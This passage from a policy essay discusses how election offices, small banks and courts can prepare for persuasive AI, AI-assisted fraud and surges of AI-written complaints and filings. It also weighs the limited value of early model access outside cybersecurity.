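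A state office could use the model early to learn which false claims it makes most convincing. It would only need to do this once and could share the results with every county. Counties still could not make voters immune to these claims. Bernardi and colleagues suggest public awareness campaigns and tools that detect AI content. These may achieve less than they hoped because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, labelling a message as AI-generated has not been shown to make it less persuasive. If manipulation succeeds, the remedies are a transparent investigation or, with strong evidence, a new election. Both require good records from the election office.

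Small institutions could also gain from persuasive AI. A local charity that can't afford canvassers could use it to raise money, though it would need someone to check the model's claims.

### Fraud

The evidence on fraud is much thinner. None of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments tested it, and giving pennies from a bonus to a real charity is very different from sending one's savings to a criminal. The results are still a reason to worry. Although persuasion fades within months, a fraud victim has to believe the story only until the money is gone.

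Small banks and services for older people should use defences that work even when the victim is completely convinced. A bank can hold an unusually large payment to a new recipient for a day and call the customer on a number it already has. A home care service can require a second employee to approve any change to a client's bank details. A customer can name a relative for the bank to contact if something looks wrong. Delaying a payment gives the bank and the family time to step in, but the experiment on slowed-down AI does not prove that payment delays work, because it limited the model's replies and not the listener's decision.

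Banks can take these steps without access to a new model, but advance notice would help because they need time to change their rules, train their staff and explain to customers why a payment is late. A community bank usually can't add a delay to its payment software, but the company that supplies its core banking system could add one for hundreds of banks at once. That company or a bank association could also use a new model early to rehearse likely scams and share the scripts with staff at small banks.

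### Documents in bulk

Much of the time to prepare for AI-written documents has already passed, because ordinary chatbots can already write long complaints and legal claims at almost no cost. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge, caused by AI agents, in the number or complexity of requests. An agent that tells people which benefits they qualify for may increase the number of claims, while one that drafts letters may make each letter longer. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions and think such flooding is probably already widespread.

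The best measurements come from American federal courts, where people without a lawyer brought 16.8 per cent of non-prisoner civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run average of about 11 per cent (Shah and Levy, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, 2026). eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 27,370 such lawsuits in 2023 and 41,490 in 2025, a rise of 52 per cent. By mid-2025, the number of filings, orders and other entries that these cases generated in their first 180 days was 158 per cent above its pre-AI level. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the share that a detector flagged as containing AI text rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026.

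Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that filings began to grow in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that household debt and weaker federal enforcement may explain much of the increase. It also questions the detector, because the accuracy test that Shah and Levy cite did not cover legal text. But the detector wrongly flagged only one of the 800 complaints they tested from before the AI period. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found a similar rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent, but it uses the same federal database and does not establish the cause. The growth is clear, and AI probably contributed, but nobody knows how much. State and local courts, which handle over 90 per cent of civil cases, may be under more pressure. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there because the rules are simpler and the fees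 lower.

Evidence from other offices is patchier:

- **Benefits:** Appeals to the British benefits department have risen by over 60 per cent since 2022, according to Computer Weekly, but this is only a correlation with the arrival of AI tools.
- **Tribunals:** New individual claims to British employment tribunals rose 28 per cent in a year to 14,000 between April and June, as reported in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026).
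- **Schools:** In England, 45 per cent of school leaders surveyed by a law firm had seen more complaints that seemed to involve AI, according to Solicitors Journal's *Parental complaints contributing to staff turnover*. They could only guess which ones did.

Length may be a bigger problem than numbers. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said that a typical complaint used to run to about two pages and that most are now around ten times as long. Suppose that an office receives 1,000 two-page complaints a year and that staff need three minutes a page. If the number rises by 10 per cent and the length tenfold, reading them takes 11 times as long:

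1,000 complaints × 2 pages × 3 minutes = 100 hours

1,100 complaints × 20 pages × 3 minutes = 1,100 hours

A form that limited each complaint to three pages would cut this to 165 hours. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that some organisations are considering word limits and templates. Others may use AI to summarise what they receive, but a summary can miss the one valid point in a 20-page letter.

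Many people are using AI to get help they could not previously afford, so these documents should not all be treated as an attack. The leader of Newport council in Wales reported a 90 per cent increase in valid complaints that seemed to involve AI, compared with 77 per cent for invalid ones, according to Thomas's *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*. Schmitz and colleagues warn that governments will probably respond with fees and other barriers instead of more capacity, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. Fees would keep out poor people with good claims as well as people with bad ones. A fairer way to avoid paperwork, described in TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services*, is to pay benefits automatically to everyone who qualifies.

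With advance notice, a court or benefit office could simplify its forms, hire staff and ask for money before the backlog grew. Early use of the new model would help a little, because an office could have it fill in the forms a few hundred times and see which questions produced pages of irrelevant text. A state's court administration could run this test for every local court, and would usually need only an ordinary account to do so.

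### What carries over from hacking

Early use of a model is so valuable in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders look for the same flaw, and the software's maker can fix it once for everyone who installs the patch. Voters, bank customers and judges have no single flaw that can be fixed for all of them. A county that learns which false claim is most persuasive still has to warn its voters, and someone can use the model to produce a different claim the next day.

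A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a software patch, since one design can protect everyone, but someone has to make, pay for and deliver every dose. A standard court form or a payment delay in shared banking software can also protect many institutions at once, but these are changes to rules, and people will look for ways around them.

The role of suppliers carries over better. A core banking company or a state court administration can prepare on behalf of hundreds of small institutions, much as the maker of a pump controller can. The value of an early warning and the shortage of people to act on one also carry over better. Ee and Kraprayoon's comparison fits documents best, because the harm there comes from institutions that can't keep up. It fits biology least, because a single outbreak could be a catastrophe.

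To prepare for AI capabilities other than hacking, a planner should spend most of the budget on warnings, supplies and staff. Early access to a model should go to the few organisations that can use it to help everyone else, such as vaccine makers, core banking companies and state election or court offices.
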